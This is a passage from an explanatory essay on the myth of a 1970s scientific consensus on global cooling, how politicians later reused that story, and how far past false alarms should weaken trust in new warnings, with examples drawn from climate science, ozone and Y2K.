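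The climatologist Helmut Landsberg was just as harsh about *The Weather Machine* (1974), by the British science writer Nigel Calder. He complained that Calder quoted his favorite scientists at length and acknowledged only in a closing remark that others disagreed. Tom Wigley, reviewing John Gribbin's *The Climatic Threat* in 1978, objected that Gribbin often presented other people's tentative statements as established fact. That year Gribbin himself warned that a casual reader of *Climates of Hunger*, by Bryson and the journalist Thomas Murray, would not get a balanced picture of the debate.

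These reviews appeared in the scientific literature, where few of the books' readers would have seen them. *Climates of Hunger* sold at least 20,000 copies and received mostly favorable reviews outside climatology. Publishers also sold alarming books about warming, such as Howard Wilcox's *Hothouse Earth* (1975), which described man-made warming melting both polar ice caps.

### Reid Bryson's campaign

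Some of the dramatic claims came from scientists. In August 1973 Bryson, who directed an environmental institute at the University of Wisconsin, bypassed peer review to publish a report arguing that dust and carbon dioxide were together pushing the African monsoon south and causing the Sahel drought. On October 18 he told a Senate hearing chaired by former vice president Hubert Humphrey that northern temperatures had been falling since 1940 and would probably keep falling for at least four decades. The prediction was wrong, as temperatures began to rise before the end of the 1970s.

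Humphrey asked whether the wider academic community shared these views. Bryson avoided the question. He disputed an earlier witness's remark about how many people were studying the subject, and said that at most three small groups in the country were working on how the climate would change and how that would affect world agriculture. The conversation then turned to Bryson's funding, which Humphrey promised to look into. Naylor concludes that Bryson gave the false impression that he had a near-monopoly on the subject.

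In May 1974 Bryson met Hubert Lamb, Hermann Flohn and several other climatologists in Bonn. They issued a statement saying that even the most optimistic experts would consider major crop failures nearly certain within a decade, and that governments that ignored the danger would face mass starvation and probably "anarchy and violence". Gwynne's food forecast a year later had little research behind it, but it was milder than their statement.

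Many of Bryson's colleagues were appalled. Naylor recounts in *Reid Bryson* that a member of a National Academy committee came to Bryson's office and told him to stop talking to reporters, and that the National Center for Atmospheric Research went to the press to counter his claims. His critics usually objected that nobody understood the climate well enough to forecast either warming or cooling. When Stephen Schneider told him that such public forecasts were dangerous, Bryson replied that he had been a weather forecaster in the Pacific during the Second World War, and that an admiral had ignored his warning of a typhoon that killed 790 sailors. Afterwards he had sworn to "stick my neck out" whenever a forecast might save a life.

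Naylor argues that this history complicates the 2008 survey's account, because a minority of academics had actively encouraged the idea of a cooling consensus. He is right that the press does not deserve all the blame. But the other scientists' objections show how unrepresentative Bryson was of the field, even though, as Weart observed, nearly every popular article on climate in the 1970s quoted him or mentioned his ideas.

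### A letter to the president

In January 1972 Kukla and another geologist, Robert Matthews of Brown University, organized a conference on how and when the present interglacial would end. Their summary appeared in *Science* that October. They wrote that, unless human activity intervened, people should expect severe cooling "within the next few millennia or even centuries". They wrote to President Nixon on December 3 (the date comes from the blog Fabius Maximus, 2009). They told him that a cooling far larger than any civilization had experienced was "a very real possibility" and "may be due very soon".

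Within two months, and with no journalist involved, the two geologists had replaced millennia or centuries with "very soon". Geologists use "soon" loosely, but Nixon may have read it in its ordinary sense. Kukla and Matthews also warned of more floods, snowstorms and killing frosts, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already be taking the cooling into account in its foreign policy.

The White House sent the letter to the State Department, which passed it to the government's main committee on atmospheric science. The committee set up a panel of four officials, including Mitchell, the scientist who had discovered the cooling. The panel answered the letter and also proposed a national program of climate research, and in 1978 Congress passed a law creating one. According to Reeves (2015), in *Scientific, Environmental, and Political Context*, the letter "energized the science agencies".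 A December 1974 government report making the case for the program included the claim that Britain's growing season had shortened by two weeks since 1950. *Newsweek* printed almost the same claim, about England, four months later.

### The CIA reports

In August 1974 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) produced two reports on climate and food. *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*, reproduced by the document archive The Black Vault, opens by stating that the West's "leading climatologists have confirmed" reports of a harmful change in the global climate. It then cites a University of Wisconsin forecast that the climate was returning to that of about 1600 to 1850, a time of drought, famine and political unrest. The other report, *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate*, refers to a "growing consensus among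 leading climatologists".

Bryson worked at Wisconsin, and Naylor notes that the first report referred to him extensively. Ten months after Bryson avoided telling a senator whether other scientists agreed with him, government analysts presented a forecast from his university alongside a claim that the leading climatologists had confirmed the change. The two reports are the best documentary support for the idea of a cooling consensus, but they are evidence of what intelligence analysts believed about climatologists, and the analysts appear to have relied heavily on one of the most controversial climatologists.

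Neither Bryson nor Kukla went on to warn about man-made warming. Bryson maintained until his death in 2008 that carbon dioxide from human activity would have little effect on global temperature, and from the 1990s he was a prominent critic of those who said otherwise. In a 2007 interview that El-Hai quotes, Kukla denied that he and his colleagues had expected the cooling to continue uninterrupted. He regarded the warming since the 1970s as mostly natural and a prelude to renewed cooling. Hannity's complaint about "the same people" fits Schneider better, since he warned first of cooling and later of warming, but he corrected his calculation within a few years.

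## How the cooling story was reused from 1990 to today

Global warming became a political issue in the United States at the end of the 1980s, and critics soon cited the cooling forecasts to cast doubt on it. In 1991 A. J. Bray argued in *Policy Review*, a conservative journal, that people should hesitate to accept warming as scientific truth because "the opposite theory was once scientific verity". Columnists, politicians and a best-selling novelist have since made the same argument, usually relying on the magazine articles rather than the climate papers.

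### Who supposedly predicted an ice age

People who tell the story differ about who expected the cooling. The examples up to 2008 in this table come from Peterson and colleagues' collection. The fact-checking site Snopes quoted the 2011 example, and the 2025 one is from E&E News' *'Con,' 'scam,' 'hoax'*.

| Year | Who told the story | Who had expected cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A. J. Bray | Scientists in general |
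| 1992 | Robert Balling, climatologist | "many outspoken climate scientists" |
| 1999 | Anthony Giddens, sociologist | "orthodox scientific opinion" |
| 2004 | A character in Michael Crichton's *State of Fear* | "all the climate scientists" |
| 2008 | George Will, newspaper columnist | "the media" |
| 2011 | John Barrasso, US senator | "the same scientists" who now predict warming |
| 2025 | President Trump | "they" |

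Will's 2008 version, in which the media "were fanning frenzy", is the closest to the evidence, although it leaves out Reid Bryson and the few other scientists who encouraged the reporters. Balling's is among the furthest from it. He claimed that scientists who expected warming in the late 1970s "were in the minority". Even Angus McFarlane's recount, which favors cooling overall, has more warming than cooling papers for 1977 to 1979.

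Giddens worded the claim more carefully, writing that orthodox opinion in the 1970s held that the world "was in a phase of global cooling". This is nearly right as a statement about the recent past, since most researchers did accept by then that temperatures had been falling since the 1940s. But he went on to accuse scientists of using the same evidence for both the cooling and warming hypotheses, so most readers would take his sentence as a statement about forecasts, and as such it is wrong. Ten years later he published *The Politics of Climate Change*, a book in favor of stronger government action, so people evidently repeat the story even when they don't want to block such action.

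Other authors used the story to make larger claims. Christopher Horner wrote in 2007 that "consensus" panic over cooling had prompted the massive funding of climate research. He was partly right, because George Kukla and Robert Matthews's 1972 letter to President Nixon helped bring about a national climate program. But the letter came from two geologists, and the officials who answered it included J. Murray Mitchell, whose own papers the survey mostly classed as predicting warming.

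Also in 2007, Fred Singer and Dennis Avery attributed "hysterical fears" to the National Academy of Sciences' experts of 1975 for mentioning a "finite possibility" of serious worldwide cooling. A finite possibility is one greater than zero, and the survey classes the Academy's report as neutral. Singer and Avery took this from an earlier book by Singer. He had edited the proceedings of the 1968 Dallas symposium at which Bryson and Mitchell disagreed about dust, so he had reason to know that the experts had never been unanimous.

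### The shortened passage from 1972

In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board in *The Washington Post*. The Board oversees the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds much of American research. In Schlesinger's version, the Board wrote that "the present time of high temperatures should be drawing to an end" and, after an ellipsis, "leading into the next glacial age". A reader would conclude that the government's scientific advisers had expected an ice age fairly soon.

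Peterson and colleagues printed the original beside the quotation. Schlesinger had replaced a phrase about a long period of considerably colder temperatures with an ellipsis. He also ended the quotation just before the Board's date for the glacial age, "some 20,000 years from now".

In its next sentence, which began with "However", the Board wrote that it was "possible, or even likely", that human interference had already changed the environment so much that the climate of the near future would "follow a different path". It went on to say that deforestation, dust and industrial waste should cool the Earth by making it reflect more sunlight, while carbon dioxide should warm it. Once volcanoes and changes in the sun were added, scientists could estimate the effects only "in terms of direction, not of amount".

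The shortened version leaves out the date, so a forecast about the distant future reads like one about the present. It also omits the next sentence, which makes an account of what nature would do by itself read like a prediction of what will happen. The Board actually thought that the near future would probably not follow the natural pattern.

The Board did not predict warming either. Schlesinger could fairly have cited the passage to show that scientists in 1972 did not know which influence would be stronger. The report probably had little influence on climate research, since the survey found no citations of it in the scientific literature up to 1983.

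In 2003, Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma read the same shortened quotation on the Senate floor and added that this was "the same timeframe" that worried "global-warming alarmists". Warnings about warming concern the coming decades and the next century or so, while the Board's date was at least 10,000 years away. His remark would have made no sense if he had included the five missing words.

Nothing shows whether Inhofe had seen the full report. The shortened quotation appeared repeatedly in the political debate, so he could have copied it in good faith. Peterson and colleagues treat the case as an example of what the political scientist Daniel Sarewitz calls "scientization", in which people select scientific facts to advance their political values.

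### From page 64 to a cover that never existed

Inhofe's main evidence in that speech was *Newsweek*'s "The Cooling World", and later politicians kept citing it. In March 2015 Senator Ted Cruz, soon to run for president, told an interviewer that he had read the article that morning. According to the Scientific American opinion piece *For Its 40th Birthday, Let's Retire Newsweek's Global Cooling Story*, Cruz used it to argue that climate science is a pretext for government control of the energy industry. The same piece quotes the Fox News host Neil Cavuto as claiming in 2014 that "nobody questioned" the cooling stories, although a 1975 *New York Times* headline had reported two articles that did.

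The radio host Rush Limbaugh and George Will both wrongly called Peter Gwynne's article a cover story. It was nine paragraphs long and ran on page 64. The mistake matters because editors put what they consider the week's most important news on the cover, so a cover story would suggest that the whole country was talking about an ice age.

An image in circulation since at least 2013 pairs a genuine 2006 *Time* cover on global warming with a forged one dated 1977 and headlined "How to Survive the Coming Ice Age". Snopes found that the forger had altered the cover of the April 9, 2007 issue, whose real cover story was "The Global Warming Survival Guide". *Time* pointed out the forgery in 2013, but people kept sharing the pair on climate-skeptic websites.

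*Time* did publish "Another Ice Age?" in 1974, so a forger had little need to invent anything. But the real title was a question, and the fake one presents the ice age as certain.

People on the other side make copying errors too. In the same article, Snopes quoted *Newsweek* as reporting that the cooling would reduce farm output "for the next century". Gwynne had written "for the rest of the century", which in 1975 meant 25 years. The misquotation makes his forecast four times as long, though the fact-checkers had no motive to exaggerate it.

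Gwynne was resigned to how politicians used his article. "It's part of the game," he said in an interview that the International Business Times quoted, and he said he hoped people did not think he shared the politicians' views.

### Lists of failed predictions

The cooling story also appears in lists of failed environmental predictions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute released one such list, *Wrong Again*, on September 18, 2019, shortly before a global climate strike. According to the Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019), the list contains 30 predictions from experts, government scientists and public figures, including former vice president Al Gore and Prince Charles.

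Such a list gives equal weight to a physicist's calculation, a politician's speech and a newspaper editor's headline, so readers cannot tell from it how well climate scientists have forecast the climate. The compilers also worked from news clippings and looked for predictions that had failed. Amplified minority predictions are unusually likely to have been both printed and wrong. An accurate forecast that most of a field shared and few reporters found exciting had no chance of inclusion.

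Some items on the list are fair criticism. Ebell, one of its two compilers, singled out forecasts about Arctic Ocean ice in a column about the list. According to Ebell, Gore predicted in 2009 that the North Pole would be free of ice in five years, and a US Navy scientist predicted that the summer ice would disappear in 2016. Both dates passed with the ice still there. These predictions count against Gore and the scientist, and against journalists who reported them without asking other specialists what they expected.

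Three weeks after the list appeared, Williams (2019) used it in the column *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, stressing that many of the wrong predictions had come from "respected scientists and government officials". He then asked readers how many restrictions and taxes they would have urged at the time to avoid the predicted calamities. The question is reasonable because acting on a false alarm has drawbacks, but the answer differs from item to item. Governments did impose restrictions in response to the ozone warning, which is also on the list.

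Such lists appeared before 2019. *Leading Voices in the Denier Choir* (Elsasser and Dunlap, 2013) gives the titles of 203 columns on climate change from 2007 to 2010. Williams wrote one called "Environmentalists' Wild Predictions" in May 2008, and John Hawkins published "10 Global Warming Doomsday Predictions" in December 2009, during the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen.

### President Trump at the United Nations

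On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "It used to be global cooling." He said that people had claimed "years ago in the 1920s and 1930s" that cooling would kill the world, that they had then said the same of warming, and that "then it started getting cooler". E&E News pointed out that global temperatures had repeatedly broken heat records over the previous decade.

Trump's dates are about forty years earlier than those other speakers cite. The world was warming in the 1920s and 1930s, and Guy Callendar would soon publish measurements that showed it. Earlier speakers had named a magazine or report that listeners could look up, but in the quoted passage Trump named neither a scientist nor a publication, which makes his version harder to check.

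Axios' *Greatest con job* (2025) reports that Trump also said in the speech that the predictions "made by the United Nations and many others" were wrong and were made by "stupid people". The UN was founded in 1945, so it cannot have made any predictions in the decades he mentioned. The argument from past false alarms usually needs to link the people who were wrong then to those warning now. Barrasso did this by claiming that they were the same scientists, and Trump by calling both groups "they".

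Trump gave the speech while his administration was considering whether to leave the UN's climate convention, the treaty that underlies the Paris climate agreement. In 2015, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes had predicted that opponents would resist more strongly as governments came closer to acting on climate change. The timing of earlier uses of the cooling story broadly fits her prediction, as do studies that count arguments of this kind.

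### How often people use the argument

The American sociologists Shaun Elsasser and Riley Dunlap took their 203 columns, by 80 writers, from Townhall, a website that republishes conservative columnists. They compared each column with a list of 103 arguments that Skeptical Science had compiled, and counted an argument once per column however often the writer repeated it. All 203 columns criticized climate science or the idea of climate change. That result covers only conservative columnists who chose to write about the subject, but some of them had very large audiences. Will alone reached an estimated 42 percent of American newspaper readers in 2007.

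The most common argument, in 129 columns (64 percent), was that scientists have no consensus on man-made warming. In 80 columns (39 percent), the writer claimed that the world is cooling. These were claims about the present, often based on a recent cold winter. The published results give no separate figure for the claim that scientists predicted an ice age in the 1970s. The columnists were most active when policy was at stake. They published 35 columns in December 2009, more than in any other month, during the Copenhagen conference and while climate scientists' stolen emails were in the news.

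Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) worked on a far larger scale in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collecting 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Thirty volunteers with good knowledge of climate science labeled a sample of paragraphs by the claim each contained. The team trained a computer model on these labels and ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs. The volunteers came from Skeptical Science, which exists to rebut such claims, but at least three of them labeled each paragraph independently. An earlier trial with 60 students had failed because the students seldom agreed with one another.

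The largest share of claims on blogs attacked climate science and the people who defend it. Think tanks focused increasingly on the costs and failings of climate policy, especially after 2008. When they attacked science, they moved after 2005 from questioning data and models toward accusing scientists and activists of alarmism, bias and corruption. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025), a review of such studies, connects this change with the publicity around Gore, the UN's climate panel and the stolen emails.

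The ice-age story belongs with the accusations of alarmism, but Coan and colleagues could not count it separately because they had too few labeled examples to train their model on the most detailed categories. One of the broader categories has "ice age" in its name, but it covers writers who expect cooling themselves. The model also missed about four in ten of the paragraphs that accused the climate movement of alarmism or corruption, so the published shares for those accusations are probably too low.

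The best figures for politicians are in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026), which applied a newer model to speeches on the floor of the US Congress since 1994. About a third of the contrarian claims were that climate policy raises costs, while attacks on the science were much rarer. Republicans made 93 percent of the contrarian claims. Questioning of the scientific consensus rose sharply in 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate treaty, and again in 2009, when Congress debated a major climate bill.

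Coan and colleagues give no figure for the cooling story here either, but it can only be a small part of what members of Congress say against climate policy.

### What the public believes

In the summer of 2010, a Yale research project surveyed 2,030 American adults. *Americans' Knowledge of Climate Change* (Leiserowitz, Smith and Marlon, 2010) reports that 35 percent thought it was "definitely true" or "probably true" that most scientists in the 1970s were predicting an ice age. Between 19 and 47 percent said they did not know the answer to each question in the same group of questions, so between 18 and 46 percent rejected the claim. The margin of error was 2 percentage points, though the survey is now sixteen years old.

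Many of the 35 percent may have been sincere. Someone who was 20 when "The Cooling World" appeared was 55 at the time of the survey. That person could well have remembered the article, or a television report like it, without knowing what climate journals were publishing.

Others mainly use the story to criticize journalists. Limbaugh complained that the news media were "confused how to play it", and *Wrong Again*, as quoted in The Washington Times (2019), blamed a media that had "enthusiastically reported" failed predictions. This complaint holds up fairly well against magazines, since Gwynne himself conceded that *Newsweek* "might have pushed the envelope". The argument becomes weak only when the speaker also discounts the scientists.

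How often people use an argument is a poor guide to whether it persuades anyone. The columnists claimed in 39 percent of their pieces that the world was cooling, but only 15 percent of the people in the Yale survey believed it. More than twice as many believed the ice-age story, which was either too rare or not distinct enough to be listed separately in the count of columns. The survey also cannot show whether the story made anyone doubt global warming, because people who already doubted it had a reason to believe that the experts had been wrong before.

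## When a past failed prediction is evidence against a new warning

A person who remembers the ice-age stories and trusts climate scientists a little less because of them may be reasoning well. People judge doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters by their past mistakes, and a source whose warnings are often wrong deserves less weight than one whose warnings are rarely wrong. Suspicion also makes sense when the person raising the alarm profits from it, for example by selling the remedy.

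Warnings are worse when forecasters can always postpone the date, because no outcome counts against them. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University news release about the study by Rode and Fischbeck, Rode said that Prince Charles had repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and had set a new date when the old one passed. The study also found that the 11 forecasts made before 2000 placed the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 made later placed it 21 years away. These averages cover many forecasters, so they don't show that individual forecasters kept moving their dates. But someone who has heard for half a century that catastrophe is about twenty years away has good reason to disregard the predicted timing.

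### An example in numbers

Suppose there are two kinds of scientific field, reliable and unreliable. Both warn in 90 percent of the cases that turn out to be dangerous. Reliable fields also warn in 10 percent of the cases that turn out to be safe, and unreliable fields in 60 percent. Before hearing any warning, a listener thinks a field is equally likely to be either kind and puts the chance of danger at 10 percent.

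The field now issues a warning. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and either kind of field warns in 90 of them. The other 900 are safe. The listener expects false warnings in 35 percent of these, or 315 cases, because 35 percent is halfway between the false warning rates of the two kinds of field, 10 and 60 percent. So 90 of the 405 warnings are true, and the warning raises the chance of danger from 10 to about 22 percent.

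Next, suppose the listener remembers an earlier case that turned out to be safe, and believes the field warned then too. An unreliable field is six times as likely as a reliable one to have given that false warning, so the odds go from even to six to one that the field is unreliable, and the chance that it is reliable drops to one in seven. The listener now expects false warnings in about 53 percent of safe cases, or 476 out of 900. Only 90 of 566 warnings are then true, or about 16 percent.

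But suppose that in the earlier case a few members of the field warned and the field as a whole did not. A reliable field stays quiet in 90 percent of safe cases and an unreliable one in 40 percent, so the odds that the field is reliable rise to nine to four. The listener then expects false warnings in about 25 percent of safe cases, or 228 out of 900. Adding the 90 true warnings gives 318 in total, of which about 28 percent are true.

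| What the listener believes about the earlier safe case | Chance the field is reliable | Expected false warnings in safe cases | Chance of danger after a new warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of no earlier case | 50% | 35% | 22% |
| The field warned | 14% | 53% | 16% |
| The field raised no alarm | 69% | 25% | 28% |

In every row, the new warning is the same and somebody once predicted a disaster that did not happen. The last two rows differ only in who made the old prediction. A listener who mistakenly blames the whole field for a few members' forecast ends up at 16 percent instead of 28, so a modest reason for trust becomes a reason for distrust.

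The 1970s were closer to the last row, since only 7 of the 71 papers in the 2008 survey pointed toward cooling and the 1979 expert panel was worried about warming. Reid Bryson's forecasts are a good reason to discount him. Lasee made the mistake in the second row by counting the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts against climate scientists. Forecasters worry about this too. One interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) said that after some inaccurate forecasts "all forecasts get tarred with the same brush", so people dismiss reliable ones.

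Even a listener certain that the field was unreliable would put the danger at 14 percent, up from 10 percent before the warning. A bad record can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the source warns more often in safe cases than in dangerous ones.

The percentages in the example are invented, and other assumptions would make the effect larger or smaller. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) models a person who hears many reports of ordinary events and a few of a rare one. In this model, after three reports of the rare event have proved false, the next one still has about a 20 percent chance of being true.

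### Choosing the comparison

The example holds only if nobody picked the earlier case for its outcome. People who want to dismiss a warning usually do pick it that way, and in a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander tried to work out why anyone finds such arguments convincing. He was responding to an argument in an online thread that people had once feared coffee, that coffee had proved safe, and that AI would therefore be safe too. Alexander called the imagined coffee disaster the "coffeepocalypse". He replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the coffee story doesn't show whether AI belongs with those or with coffee.

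Alexander then tried to defend the argument. If the coffee story shows only that worried people can be wrong, it refutes anyone who is completely certain of disaster, but few people are. The speaker may want to remind listeners of a long series of groundless panics, such as the one about violent video games. Then the speaker has to show that such panics are more common than dangers people ignored. Alexander's examples of ignored dangers included tobacco and lead in gasoline. Or the story might be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on whether the speaker came across it by chance or went looking for it.

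With the numbers above, a reliable field that faces 20 safe cases will raise at least one false alarm 88 percent of the time, and an unreliable field practically always will. If a critic searches the record and reports one false alarm, the listener therefore learns almost nothing about whether the field is reliable. The listener's estimate of the chance of danger after a new warning should fall only from 22 percent to 21 percent.

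Alexander admitted that his own side argues this way too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI risk, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against certainty that superintelligent AI is impossible. But one wrong denial is no better as evidence about AI than one groundless fear.

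In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's readers offered more reasonable defenses than the coffee argument. One suggested that people are applying a rule of thumb that threats promoted by those who stand to gain from them mostly come to nothing. Another thought the real target was experts' long-range forecasts. Alexander had listed the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass deaths that someone had prophesied, and this reader knew a person who would answer that nobody had predicted them far enough ahead. These defenses need different evidence, about who profits from the warning and how well experts in that field have forecast over decades. The coffee story is no evidence about experts' forecasts because, as another reader pointed out, the thread blamed kings, queens and sellers of alcohol for the fears.

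The coffee story isn't even a clear false alarm. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander noted that people who met in them did help to organize the French Revolution. A year later, in *The doomers were right*, algon33 added other old warnings that had partly come true, such as the one that machines would put textile workers out of work, but conceded that the benefits were usually larger than the harms. These examples are hand-picked, so, like the coffee story, they can't show how often warnings come true.

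To avoid this problem, people have to choose the reference class before they know which answer it will give, based on features such as who gave the warning, on what evidence and how far in advance.

### Remembering the failures

People also remember some outcomes better than others, so even an honest search of memory produces a biased sample. Experts who are embarrassingly wrong make a good story. When experts fail to warn of a disaster, the story has no obvious main character, as another of Alexander's readers pointed out. When a warning comes true, people tend to remember the disaster rather than the warning.

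Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the science-policy literature and interviewed regulatory experts for cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that was minor or did not exist. They found 88 claimed cases and judged that few were authentic (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007). In a report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner noted that most of the agency's own case studies involved early warnings that nobody acted on (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, 2013).

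Neither collection is a random sample. The agency compiled its reports to draw lessons from ignored warnings, so they contain many, and the team that judged the 88 cases was defending precaution against its critics. The two reviews therefore can't establish whether false alarms are rarer than ignored warnings, but they do show that many of the warnings people cite as false alarms were not.

### Harms that people prevented

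The ozone warning on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list looks like a false alarm because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit these gases under the Montreal Protocol.

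The evidence that people averted severe ozone loss is about as good as evidence of an averted harm gets. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and similar chemicals and their production grew by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of the ozone it had in 1980. The growth rate is an assumption, but laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations have firmly established that the chemicals destroy ozone. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals, to work as well as it did.

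The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Organizations worldwide spent about 300 billion US dollars preparing for it, according to an estimate in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided that programmers had exaggerated the problem to earn more money.

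These skeptics could point out that countries such as South Korea and Russia had done much less and fared nearly as well. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gave several replies. Large companies in countries with less active governments, such as Italy and Spain, had worked on the problem anyway. Countries that started late got help from those that had already paid for repairs. Smaller organizations had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed their computers.

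In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin judged most of the Y2K spending unproductive "or, at least, misdirected". In a later post, *Y2K*, he acknowledged that programmers in large organizations had fixed plenty of bugs, while many small businesses and schools had waited for something to break. He also wrote that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was. Quiggin had predicted few critical failures anywhere, so he had a stake in the answer, but the experience of those who waited is hard to reconcile with the worst forecasts. The fault was real, but the repairs probably prevented a smaller disaster than many people had feared.

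"We prevented it" is therefore a claim that needs evidence, since anyone could otherwise use it to excuse a failed forecast. The evidence supports the claim for ozone, because scientists understood the mechanism, measured it and could model what would have happened without action, but it only partly supports the claim for Y2K.

### Why most good warnings come to nothing

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $50. Taking it saves money on average if the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. At exactly 2 percent, nothing happens after 49 of every 50 warnings, and people who take the precaution every time spend $50 to save $50. At 4 percent, nothing happens after 48 of every 50 warnings, but the same $50 saves $100.

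Most of a person's warnings may turn out to be false alarms even if every one was worth giving. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, made this point on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, she wrote, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to save the flock once. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who worries openly about something that turns out fine. Grace thinks this makes people who see real risks from AI afraid to mention them.

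The arithmetic assumes that the precaution always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. The arithmetic also assumes that a false alarm does no harm beyond the wasted precaution. If each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning, which field studies and experiments can test, the harm is greater.

One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any number of alarms, because someone who always says "there was only a small chance" never has to admit a mistake. Grace accepts the problem and doesn't want to give alarmists "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". She proposes scoring the whole track record of a person or movement, including both hits and misses. The scorer can then check calibration, which is how closely the probabilities forecasters state match how often the events occur.

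Such scoring can catch someone who keeps giving small probabilities that are too high, but it takes many predictions. If a forecaster gives 50 independent warnings of a 2 percent danger and is right about the odds, the chance that none of the disasters happens is still 36 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 150 warnings. For a forecaster who says "50 percent" each time, it falls below 5 percent after five. Few people give 150 warnings in a lifetime, so for rare dangers it makes more sense to score a group, or the smaller predictions that the same people make along the way. Scoring also requires forecasters to state a probability and a date, which many leave out.

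### Two records from climate science

Two research teams have scored past climate forecasts, with opposite results. One team, Rode and Fischbeck, found that all 48 expired forecasts of catastrophe were wrong, and that about 43 percent of all 79 forecasts they studied included no mention of uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts, and non-scientists in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that left it out also had more search results, so the forecasters the public was most likely to come across were often the least qualified. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Magazines in the 1970s amplified cooling forecasts in much the same way.

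Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature with the temperatures observed after publication. They included every paper they could find from before the early 1990s that gave a series of both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and used the reports of the UN's climate panel for later years. Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four projected too much warming and three too little.

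They also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with observations, and a score below 0 means that the projection did worse than simply assuming no change. The average was 0.69. These are the scores for the 1970s:

| Projection | Years scored | Skill score | Compared with observed warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | Consistent |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | Consistent |
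| Benton, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | Consistent |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | Too little |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | Consistent |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | Consistent |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | Too much |

J. Murray Mitchell, who had discovered the cooling, had the highest score of the decade. Rasool and Schneider's paper, which is the one most often cited as a prediction of an ice age, had the lowest score of all 17 because its model responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide.

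Some of the good scores involved luck. Most of the 1970s models ignored the heat that the oceans absorb and treated the atmosphere as adjusting to extra carbon dioxide at once, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the total push toward warming too small, and the two errors partly canceled out. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which measured warming relative to the size of the push in each model. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, but Mitchell's was not.

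James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection does better on the second test. His middle scenario, which he called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54 percent. Critics have cited it as a failed prediction, and it was a poor forecast of temperature. But much of the error came from overestimating future methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Governments were starting to restrict CFCs at the time, so some of the error may have arisen because they heeded the warning about ozone. Once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for the error in the gases, his model matched the observations.

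Hausfather and colleagues were judging work in their own field, and one of them, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model. But they chose projections by what the papers contained rather than by how they turned out, and they published their data and code. Their result covers only average global temperature, not whether warming will cause famines or the collapse of societies. Those outcomes depend on how people respond, which is where Fischbeck finds the problem with the apocalyptic forecasts. The 48 misses are therefore good evidence against the next dated prediction of collapse but very weak evidence against a temperature projection.

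## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Issuing many warnings for each real disaster makes sense only if people keep responding to them. The false-alarm effect, also called the cry-wolf effect, occurs when people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. Forecasters worry about it. As Hurricane Sandy approached the eastern United States in 2012, the National Weather Service asked residents who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) quotes that message and compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Researchers have mostly used weather warnings to test whether the public sees false alarms that way.

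### Tornado warnings and casualties

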